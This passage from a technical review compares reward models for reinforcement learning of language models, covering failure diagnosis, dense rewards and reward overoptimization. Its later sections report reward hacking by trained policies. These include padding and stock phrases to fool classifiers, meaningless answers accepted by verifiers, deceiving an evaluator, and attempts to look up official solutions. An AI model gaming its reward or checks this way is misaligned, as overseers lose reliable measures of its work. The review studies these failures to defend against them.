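In GPT-4's ratings, the smaller policy gained more from PrefBERT than the larger one (26 points against 17). The two similarity measures also hurt it far more, nearly ruining its performance. In this experiment the smaller policy was easier to steer in both directions, the opposite of what *BabyStories* suggests. One likely reason is that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could already follow instructions, while the small GPT-2 in *BabyStories* could barely tell a story.

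The rewards disagree on one published example, a prompt asking for a 66-word petition to save the television series *The Exorcist*. A human rater gave a 58-word answer a 4 and a 688-word answer a 1. PrefBERT also scored the short answer higher, 0.82 to 0.45. BERTScore wrongly favoured the long answer, 0.82 to 0.80, and GRPO's rescaling could turn that small gap into a strong training signal for the long answer. GRM also scored the long answer higher, 0.37 to 0.22.

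The human ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Four of the paper's authors rated the answers, without seeing which model had written each one. The paper describes 150 rated prompts, but five of the seven published success rates correspond exactly to whole numbers of answers out of 82. If each rate is based on 82 answers, PrefBERT's lead over the starting model is about 1.7 standard errors. PrefBERT had a reference answer for every prompt, as did POLAR and the Italian exam encoder. The study didn't test a judge.

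A reward doesn't need any model behind it to change a policy. Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, trained the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 medical prompts with a formula as the reward. For an answer with $n$ words, of which $V$ are different, the reward is

$$f = \min\!\left(\frac{n}{50},\,1\right) + \frac{V}{n} + 0.3\,[\text{has a sentence-ending mark}] - 0.3\,[n<5]$$

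with a floor of 0.01. After about 150 steps of PPO, the average answer had grown from 34.2 to 62.8 tokens and from 2.1 to 4.6 sentences, and its vocabulary was more varied. The researchers describe the new answers as better organised, with clearer warning signs and next steps.

Neither the reward nor any of the measurements covers medical accuracy. Fifty different words in random order, followed by a full stop, would earn the maximum reward of 2.3. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this, and saw no loss of accuracy when they compared answers to five prompts. The published rewards also don't match the formula. A 20-word sentence with 16 different words should earn 1.5, but the paper gives about 1.3 as the top of the range and shows average rewards near 0.5 late in training. The code may have used different weights.

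The study shows how easily a policy can learn to write longer answers when the reward favors length. It does not address classifiers or judges. Also, seven billion parameters is small only compared with the largest medical models.

### Five causes of failure and how to tell them apart

A policy that doesn't improve looks much the same whatever the cause. The measurements below separate the main possibilities.

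| Cause | What to measure | Sign of this cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable optimization | Changes in the weights, KL divergence and reward, over several seeds | No change at all, a sudden collapse, or seeds that disagree | Correct the numerical or software fault, or take smaller steps |
| No good samples | Share of prompts with at least one good answer among many samples | Most prompts have none | Train on example answers first, or sample more |
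| Near-equal rewards | Spread of scores across answers to one prompt, against the spread across repeated scores of one answer | The two spreads are similar | Average several scores, rank the answers, or change the reward model |
| Gaming | Reward and an independent assessment at several checkpoints | The reward rises while the assessment falls | Stop earlier, or repair the reward |
| Too little capacity | Quality after imitation of good answers | Still poor on new prompts, while a larger model does well | Use a larger policy or a narrower task |

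Optimization comes first because a technical fault there can look like any of the other problems. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) reports an especially misleading fault from PPO runs on five models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The runs used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices instead, but some versions of the standard software froze the added matrices too. The policy wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and the trainer computed a loss, but the policy did not change. A developer who saw only the flat reward curve might have blamed the reward model.

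Haque and colleagues traced another fault to bfloat16, a low-precision number format. PPO depends on the ratio between new and old probabilities, which software computes by subtracting two nearly equal logarithms. In bfloat16, this subtraction loses most of the useful digits. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, some ratios exceeded a million within the first few steps. They switched to a more precise format, limited extreme rewards, skipped batches with large ratios, and restored the previous weights whenever an update produced invalid numbers.

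With Pythia-70M, the uncorrected software produced no change, and with a partial repair the run crashed in the first batch. The full set of repairs let the run finish, but the reward still fell slightly, by 0.075, so instability was not the only problem.

A strong KL penalty or its equivalent can also make a policy seem unable to learn. Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing policies with an answer-only judge and changed only $\beta$, DPO's counterpart to the KL coefficient. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the policy hardly changed, with a recorded KL divergence of about 0.06 and a peak rating of 357 points. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.002 raised the divergence to about 0.89 and the peak rating to 1122 points.

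#### No good samples

A developer can check for this cause by sampling from the policy before training and having a person or a reliable checker mark the answers. A single prompt needs many samples. If none of 64 answers is good, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% (the 95% upper confidence limit), and at that rate 31% of groups of eight would contain at least one good answer. Pooling a few hundred prompts gives a much better estimate.

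Haque and colleagues propose perplexity as a test that takes less compute. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in real text. At a perplexity of 20, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers trained each of their five models separately on simple stories, news articles and Wikipedia text, which gave fifteen PPO runs, and they recommend PPO only if perplexity is below 20.

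Of the eight runs that started below that line, five raised the average reward by more than 0.2, and the other three, all on news, did not raise it. None of the seven runs above the line gained more than 0.05, and one lost 1.04. Across all fifteen, three gains and one loss were statistically significant. So fluency seems necessary at this scale, but not sufficient.

The perplexity threshold of 20 is tentative, though. Each reward model started from the same tuned model as its policy, so a weak policy usually came with a weak reward model. The reward models also learned from artificially damaged text, which was cut off mid-sentence, shuffled, or taken from a different passage. A model that detects such damage may be unable to rank the answers a policy writes. The reward model used in training also measured the improvement, so some of the gains could come from the policy exploiting that model's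 errors. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so a limit of 20 won't carry over to other model families. In *BabyStories*, the two GPT-2 models had similar perplexities (24.1 and 22.7), yet only the larger one improved.

The usual remedy is to train on example answers before reinforcement learning. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026) did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that finds and repairs security flaws in scripts, and the reinforcement learning substantially improved its repairs. The researchers also applied the same reward directly to the untuned model. They describe the result as consistent with earlier findings that such training needs a starting model that already succeeds some of the time. Similarly, Wei and colleagues' greeting classifier worked only after the policy had learned from examples.

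Training a model to imitate poor examples can make it worse. In the PrefBERT experiments, training the three-billion-parameter policy to imitate the reference answers cut its success rate from 53.2% to 14.1%, as rated by GPT-4. Many of the references were casual Reddit replies, and the policy copied their brevity and vagueness.

There is little evidence so far that teacher-written pairs help. In the dialogue study, they raised accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 4.1 for pairs with real replies. The teacher's replies and the random child utterances differed in author as well as relevance, so the model could tell them apart by style alone. During training, it separated them sooner than it separated the natural pairs, which fits this explanation. A fairer test would use two replies from the same teacher, one written for the right remark and one for a different remark.

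#### Near-equal rewards

A judge's grades can vary because the answers differ or because the judge is inconsistent. If the judge grades each answer $m$ times, the share of variance in the average grades that reflects real differences between answers is

$$R = \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{V_{\text{answers}} + V_{\text{repeat}}/m}$$

where $V_{\text{answers}}$ is the variance between answers to the same prompt and $V_{\text{repeat}}$ is the variance between repeated grades of one answer. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.6. With a single grade, $R$ is 0.2, so 80% of what the policy responds to is noise. With nine grades, $R$ rises to 0.69. A classifier normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its $R$ is 1 even if its scores are wrong.

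A flat reward curve is weaker evidence than this measurement. During GRPO, the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 and the BERTScore reward by 0.25. The researchers suggest that the signal was too weak, but the same curves would appear if the scores varied widely and the policy couldn't raise them.

#### Gaming

A second assessment can detect gaming if it does not share the reward model's weaknesses. GPT-4 did not meet that condition in the PrefBERT study. It rated the GRM-trained policy highest among the trained three-billion-parameter policies, while people rated that policy below the untrained one. Answer length would have revealed the problem early, because the policy's answers had reached the 1,024-token limit by step 60.

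*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a benchmark that can correct its scores for style. After training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's score depended heavily on whether the correction was on, and its answers had grown longer. Answer lengths stayed much steadier with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. In *Lightweight Yet Secure*, an early reward counted only how many of the real flaws the model found. That reward kept rising while the share of reported flaws that were real fell. The developers noticed this by reading outputs from intermediate checkpoints.

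#### Too little capacity

When a small model fails, people tend to blame its capacity first, but that explanation is the hardest to prove. A developer can at least rule it out by training the policy to imitate good answers and testing it on new prompts. If the policy writes good answers, it has enough parameters for the task, so the reward or the algorithm must have failed. If it doesn't, the examples may be at fault. Capacity is the likely cause only if a larger model succeeds with the same examples.

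None of the failures above is a clear case by this standard. DPO improved the 135-million-parameter dialogue model, at least on its narrow test, so the model could still learn. *BabyStories* did not include such a test. In Haque and colleagues' runs, the only significant loss came from the largest model, Pythia-410M, on Wikipedia text.

### Dense rewards

A single score for a 200-token answer doesn't show which tokens were good. Dense rewards give each token, or each short stretch of text, its own score. They could help a weak policy because an answer that fails overall may still begin well.

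Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, obtain dense rewards from a pair of small language models, one tuned on preferences ($\pi^*$) and one untuned ($\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$). If the tuned model is the best policy for some reward, the reweighting formula for film reviews also works backwards and recovers that reward as a sum over tokens:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

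The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between answers. Suppose a review begins "The film was". If the tuned model gives "wonderful" a probability of 0.08 and the untuned model gives it 0.02, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.39. If they give "dull" probabilities of 0.005 and 0.02, the logarithm is −1.39. The policy would get feedback at that word instead of at the end of the review. Zhou and colleagues also show that the running total estimates how good the finished answer is likely to be, so a program can compare unfinished answers.

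Scores from a pair of small models were used to guide larger models as they wrote, without training them. The large model writes several short continuations, the small pair scores them, and the program keeps the best and continues from there. A pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models steered larger GPT-2 and Llama models towards positive reviews and better summaries. A seven-billion-parameter pair raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 34.4% to 37.9%, though the small models' own win rates were only about 10%.

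This is good evidence that small models can supply useful token-level scores, but Zhou and colleagues did not train a policy on those scores, so it doesn't show that a small policy learns better from them. The method is also partly circular for a small policy, because it requires a small model that has already been tuned. If the token scores add up to the original reward, the best policy stays the same. Dense rewards can make that policy easier to find, but only if the policy being trained sometimes writes a promising beginning.

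### Policy size and reward type together

To find out whether small policies do better with classifiers, researchers would need to train small and large policies with both classifiers and judges. A literature search found no study that does this. The nearest ones each leave out a part:

| Study | Rewards compared | Policy sizes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | One classifier | 125M and 774M | A judge |
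| Padovani and colleagues | Word overlap, encoder similarity, teacher likelihood, judge | 135M | A second policy size |
| *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* | Two number-scoring models and two similarity measures | 1.5B and 3B | A judge |
| Raychev and colleagues | Answer-only and reasoning judges | 0.6B to 8B | A classifier |
| Wang and colleagues, *RRC* | Classifier and judge from the same model | 7B and 8B | A small policy |

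Raychev and colleagues' design comes closest, and with their 0.6-billion-parameter policy neither kind of judge was clearly better. Comparing results across the rows is risky because the tasks, algorithms and starting models all differ.

The missing experiment needs four groups of runs. If $Q$ is the average final quality in a group, the quantity of interest is

$$\big(Q_{\text{small, classifier}}-Q_{\text{small, judge}}\big)-\big(Q_{\text{large, classifier}}-Q_{\text{large, judge}}\big)$$

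A positive value would mean that classifiers have an advantage specific to small policies, beyond any general one. The estimate combines the noise of all four groups. If repeated runs differed by a standard deviation of five points, as they did for some image-generation rewards, detecting a five-point effect at two standard errors would take 16 runs per group, or 64 in all. That amount of compute is manageable for very small policies, since all of Haque and colleagues' experiments, including fifteen PPO runs, took about 16 GPU-hours.

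The researchers would also have to match the two policies' starting success rates, for instance by giving the larger one harder prompts. Otherwise a difference in their results might only reflect how often each policy wrote a good answer before training.

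## How each kind of reward model is gamed in training

A reward with widely spread scores gives a small policy something to learn from, but some of that spread can be error. Suppose each score is an answer's true quality, which has a variance of 1, plus an independent error. If one reward model's errors have a variance of 0.25 and another's have a variance of 4, their scores have variances of 1.25 and 5. The second model has four times the reward variance but is a much worse guide to quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when quality and error are normally distributed, the expected gain in true quality is the gain in score times the share of score variance that comes from quality. That share is 0.8 for the first model and 0.2 for the second, so an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1.6 points better under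 the first and 0.4 points better under the second.

GRPO's rescaling can turn even a small error of this kind into a large advantage. *SoliReward* (2025) describes a similar problem in video generation, where two classifiers had comparable accuracy but one trained a worse video model. *SoliReward* attributes the worse result to that classifier's occasional, abnormally high scores, which produced very large advantages.

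### True reward rises and then falls

Independent error wastes some of the training, but it can't make true quality fall while the score rises. That happens only if the link between score and quality breaks down as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a classifier may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

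Their 2022 experiment measured the result. A six-billion-parameter classifier served as the truth and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these pairs to train classifiers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then trained GPT-3 policies on the classifiers' scores using PPO. The true reward rose, peaked and fell, even as the trained classifier's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed

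$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects the early gains, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the classifier's errors overtake them. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the true reward peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d^*$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.8 at a KL divergence of about 20, then falls back to zero by about 148. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 moves the peak to a divergence of about 106 and raises the gain there to 3.1.

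In the experiment, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all classifier sizes while $\beta$ fell as size increased, so training against a larger classifier could run longer and improve the model more. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, classifiers of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model.

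Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the true gain satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more divergence can't raise the limit, so the divergence that developers allow should grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles $\log M$. By this rule, 500 times as much data justifies about twice the divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

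Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on classifiers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. For the smallest classifier, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the test hardly distinguishes between them. It clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$, which explained only 57.1%.

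However, they selected or reweighted answers sampled from the starting model instead of training a policy. Reinforcement learning can produce text that the starting model would almost never write. The proof also depends on the comparisons being the only source of information about quality. A judge built on a pretrained language model can also draw on its pretraining, so the limit may not apply to it.

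### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, offer an extreme case. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was neither a classifier nor a generative model. It was a hand-written formula based on the number of citations $c$, legal terms $l$ and words $w$:

$$r = 1.0\,\tilde c + 0.7\,\tilde l + 0.3\,\tilde w$$

Each count with a tilde is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and limited to between −3 and 3. The formula does not depend on whether the text contains an answer or whether that answer is right.

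| Measure on 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Monitoring score for legal style (maximum 1) | 0.836 | 0.982 |

Accuracy collapsed because the policy rarely gave an answer. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was higher, but that figure is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, it got one of five right.

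A separate monitoring score, which mostly measured length, came close to its ceiling, but the training reward's smoothed average rose only from about −0.5 to 1.7, out of a maximum of 6. A developer who waits for the training reward to approach its maximum may therefore notice the damage far too late.

This reward gave answers clearly different scores but ranked them in the wrong order. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 even when it was correct, while the policy's texts averaged about 1.0 in the second half of training. Sahoo and Shenk calculate that a correctness bonus would have to exceed this gap of about two points for a short correct answer to outscore those texts.

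The cause of the missing answers is less certain. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, the system cut off all text at 256 tokens, and the formula rewarded more words than would fit. The policy may have learned to avoid answering, or it may have reached the limit before it got to the answer. The study used one random seed and did not test the trained model with a higher token limit.

### Shortcuts that classifiers learn

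A classifier can pick up similar shortcuts from its training data. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on which answer won, so any feature that winning answers tend to share can raise the score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that a standard classifier outputs one number with no measure of uncertainty, which makes it overconfident.

*HARVE* (2026) tested eight public classifiers, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one sound and one altered to exploit a shortcut the classifiers were likely to use. Each classifier scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average. But when the altered answer left out its expressions of uncertainty, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B favoured the sound answer only 21% of the time. Larger classifiers were not reliably better, since one with 20 billion parameters did worse in most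 categories than Skywork classifiers with three and eight billion.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tracked such shortcuts during training and tried to remove them as they appeared. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy to write either counselling replies or short stories. The counselling classifier had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the story classifier was an eight-billion-parameter model from *LitBench*.

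Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent answers with their scores and looked for bad habits among the high-scoring ones. It wrote a description of any new habit that appeared in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller judge then checked every answer against the list, and each habit it found cost half a point:

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the classifier's score, and $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. An answer that scores 1.2 but shows two listed habits ends up with 0.2, below an answer that scores 0.9 and shows none. A habit is removed from the list once no sampled answer shows it.

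The table shows scores on outside benchmarks, which range from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories. "Late" is the average over steps 150 to 200.

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Stories, best | Stories, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Classifier with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Policies trained with the classifier alone got the higher classifier scores in both tasks but did worse on the benchmarks. By the end of that training, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy also developed habits in its written reasoning, which the classifier never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum behind the story prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

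Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling classifier. They retrained it on its original 30,000 or so pairs plus about 15,000 new ones that targeted the known habits. The next policy learned mostly different habits, and its benchmark score again rose and then fell. The classifier's static accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so this measure was not a useful warning either time.

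Language models supplied all the benchmark ratings, and the one that rated both tasks also wrote the penalties. Two other models confirmed the counselling result, with late gains of 0.46 and 0.64 points compared with the original 0.45, but no other model checked the story result. Still, the method suggests that it is useful to have a classifier score overall quality and a generative judge look only for specific faults.

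### Which verifiers held up in mathematics

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared several verifiers, which decide whether a policy's final answer matches a known correct one. A rule-based program almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected about 14% of correct ones, often because the notation differed (such as 45° instead of π/4). The researchers therefore had a language model recheck its rejections. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used GPT-4o to check whether the rewards were deserved.

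With rules alone, the policy averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding a prompted 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model raised this to 57.3%. The researchers then fine-tuned that model to verify answers, which improved its accuracy on a fixed set of answers but made training worse. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment fell, because the policy had begun to give meaningless answers that the verifier accepted. The policy's best average with this verifier was 55.6%. On science questions, the policy trained with the same verifier scored 35.9%, compared with 36.4% before training and 41.4% with rules alone.

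The researchers also tested verifiers directly, using wrong answers designed to mislead them. The percentages below are averages over six kinds of manipulation.

| Verifier | Parameters | Verdict | Misleading answers accepted | Gaming in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, prompted | 1.5B | After reasoning | 18% | None seen |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 1.5B | After reasoning | 22% | Severe |
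| General-Verifier | 1.5B | After reasoning | 14% | None seen |
| xVerify | 3B | Direct | 0.4% | None seen |
| Qwen2.5-Math, prompted | 72B | After reasoning | 16% | Not tried |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 72B | After reasoning | 0.5% | Not tried |

When xVerify supplied the second check, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer "discriminative" verifiers. They suggest that misleading text can steer a verifier's written reasoning, and that training a model to make right-or-wrong decisions teaches it to ignore irrelevant features.

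However, xVerify is classed as discriminative in the experiment because it gives a verdict without reasoning. That makes it closer to an answer-only judge than to a classifier with a score layer, so the experiment doesn't show which of those two is harder to game. xVerify was also trained differently from the other verifiers, and one of the fine-tuned reasoning verifiers resisted gaming in training too. In the open-ended tasks of the reasoning-judge study, answer-only judges led to severe gaming. xVerify has the much narrower task of comparing two short mathematical answers, which may have protected it more than its direct verdict did.

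A policy can raise its reward by exploiting a verifier's wrongful acceptances, but not its wrongful rejections. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter policy on deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact program scored every answer. The policy gamed one lenient verifier by padding its answers, which lowered the true reward in every repeated run. Strict rules also have a drawback, since some answers are hard to check by rule. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier becomes much more important for such answers.

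### Does understanding context make a judge harder to game?

Some evidence supports this idea. Among the general Qwen2.5 models that Huang and colleagues prompted, the 1.5-billion-parameter version accepted about 7% of the misleading answers and the 72-billion-parameter version accepted 0.5%. But the mathematics version of the largest model accepted 16%, so specialized training in a subject evidently doesn't prevent a judge from accepting misleading answers.

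Training also tests a judge much harder than a fixed set of misleading answers does. For example, some of Liu and colleagues' policies learned to deceive even the reference evaluator, gpt-oss-120b. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that a generative reward model gave perfect rewards to a policy that got almost no answers right on the test. Without strict limits on the format, the policy could get the reward model to grade something other than the assigned problem.

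*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests why a judge with better understanding may still be gamed. When a policy was trained on only a fifth of the usual data, its ability to convince a judge carried over to new questions better than its ability to solve them. The policy may be able to exploit the same weakness in a judge on almost any question, but it has to solve each mathematics problem separately. A judge can therefore understand nearly every ordinary answer and still misjudge the kind that training makes common. A capable judge may detect padding and stock phrases, but the evidence doesn't support relying on its understanding alone.

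### Do weak policies game rewards less?

The evidence on how policy size affects gaming is mixed. In the coding experiments of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), gaming appeared only above a certain model size, and its measured rate was 0.48 at 7 billion parameters and 0.65 at 14 billion. Gao and colleagues found almost no difference between policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both reached their peak true reward at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between the classifier's score and the true reward was similar for both.

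*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that the policy's size had little effect. It trained 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter Qwen2.5 policies to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against written criteria. As training went on, a panel of stronger models rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited, at a comparable rate for all three policies.

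*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite pattern in coding agents, where stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests. This may reflect differences in programming skill more than in gaming, because a weak model can pass the visible tests without gaming them and still write code that fails the hidden ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such comparisons, does not infer a general effect of size because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks.

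Whether a policy learns to game the judge may depend less on its size than on how often it already writes answers that fool the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) links the start of gaming to this rate. One policy produced only five such answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to game the judge. At that rate, about one in 2,000 groups of eight samples would contain such an answer. A weak policy can fail to find an elaborate exploit for the same reason it fails to find good answers.

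Almost any policy can learn simple shortcuts, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models relied more on features such as length. In Wang's experiment on judge size, a policy with only half a billion parameters got its 1.5-billion-parameter judge to accept nearly every wrong solution. So weak policies also game rewards, probably in simpler ways than stronger ones do.

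A weak policy can also make a reward model look safer than it is. In Huang and colleagues' study, the prompted 1.5-billion-parameter verifier accepted 18% of the misleading answers, but the seven-billion-parameter policy never exploited it. The researchers suspect their policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. A developer who tests a reward model on a small policy would need to test it again before using it to train a larger one.

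## What developers report using, and what it costs

Several companies that train large models have published their choice between classifier and generative reward models. NVIDIA describes its rewards in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Moonshot AI describes its rewards in *Kimi K2* (2025), and DeepSeek does so in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). All three companies use a program to check answers where possible, and generative reward models for open-ended tasks.

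### Which reward for which task

| Task | Reward | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, multiple-choice science | Match with the known answer | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
| Programming | Test cases | *Nemotron 3 Nano*, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| Output in a fixed data format | Program that checks the format | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
| Office tasks with software tools | Match between the final database and the correct one | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
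| Resisting instructions hidden in documents | Program that looks for the forbidden action | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| Subtle instructions over several turns, questions on long documents | Prompted judge | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
| Open-ended chat | Trained reasoning judge | All three NVIDIA reports |
| Open-ended writing | The policy itself, judging by written criteria | *Kimi K2* |
| Hard-to-check tasks in general | The policy itself, trained to judge by written criteria | *DeepSeek-V4* |

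The stage of Nemotron 3 Nano's training that covers checkable tasks draws on about 350,000 tasks. Programs grade most of them, and prompted judges grade only about 15,000. Judges may grade a different share of the tasks actually used in training, because the developers fix the mix of subjects in each batch.

Programmatic checks have weaknesses too. Nano's format check does not assess the output's content, so a badly wrong summary in the right format receives full reward. For Nemotron 3 Ultra's programming tasks, the developers had to stop the model from looking up the official solution. They deleted all later versions of the code from the model's working copy and blocked attempts to download them.

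*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds Qwen3 and GLM-5 to the models whose developers use written criteria. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. The survey warns that developers often only partly document these practices.

### The reasons developers give

DeepSeek's developers write that they "dispense with" conventional scalar reward models, which need extensive human annotation. Instead, the policy judges its own answers, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. The developers expect the model's reasoning ability to make its scores more robust, and they report good results from a small but varied set of human annotations, but they give no figures alongside these claims. A policy that judges itself may overlook its own mistakes. The method is a poor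 fit for a very small policy, since the small prompted judges in Wang, Brahman and colleagues' tests did little better than guessing.

In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA says it uses a generative reward model because such models "generalize better than traditional Bradley-Terry models" and so lower the risk of reward gaming. It cites other studies for this. The matched experiments in *GRAM* and *Long-form RewardBench* gave conflicting results on whether generative models generalize better.

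Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers had noticed that larger and more capable policies exploited weaknesses in the reward model more often, particularly when the reward model was small. Reasoning judges reduced the problem but left "substantial failure cases", so they trained a new judge from Ultra itself. Another reason they give is that this judge can follow principles written in its prompt, so after each round of training they can correct a fault in the policy by editing those principles. A classifier would normally need new training data.

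### How NVIDIA's judge produces a reward

The judge for Nemotron 3 Nano started from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for any one token. It reads two answers, writes about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It then ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained it using GRPO with the reward

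$$R=-10\,I_{\text{format}}-|P_{h1}-G_{h1}|-|P_{h2}-G_{h2}|-|P_r-G_r|$$

Here $P$ marks the judge's predictions and $G$ the reference ratings, for the two helpfulness scores ($h1$, $h2$) and the ranking ($r$). $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format. If the judge predicts scores of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 3, and the reference ratings are 5, 3 and 2, its reward is −2. Unlike a reward for correct verdicts alone, this reward penalises the judge for misjudging how much better an answer is.

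During policy training, each prompt gets 16 answers. NVIDIA compares each answer with the next one and the last with the first, which takes 16 judge calls instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Every answer appears in two comparisons, once in each position, and its reward is the average of its two scores. If two answers in a comparison have equal scores, the judge's ranking separates them. With a ranking of 3, for example, two scores of 4 become 4.5 and 3.5. This avoids many of the ties that occur when judges only grade answers.

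*Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses the same base model for its judge but compares every pair of answers to get a higher-quality signal. With 16 answers per prompt, this takes 7.5 times as many calls.

The judge receives only the final answer, and Nano's reasoning before the answer grew quickly during training. The developers therefore added a length term to the judge's score. Within each group, the answer with the shortest reasoning gets half a point more than the one with the longest, and the shortest answer likewise gets half a point more than the longest. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer also get bonuses if their scores are in the top fifth of the group. The policy's output became about 30% shorter, with no loss of accuracy.

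### What a developer's choice can show

These reports show that training with very large reasoning judges is practical at full scale. They don't show that a classifier would have done worse, because that would require a second run with the same policy, data and compute. The developers had other reasons to prefer judges, including needing fewer annotations, being able to edit the criteria, and already having large language models to use as judges. All three companies release their models' weights, so their choices may not be typical of developers that don't.

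Their policies are also rarely weak. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, while Moonshot's later model has 2.8 trillion, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). Even Nano, with about 30 billion parameters, already solved some tasks every time, and its developers had to remove them. With a weak policy, the usual problem is tasks that it never solves.

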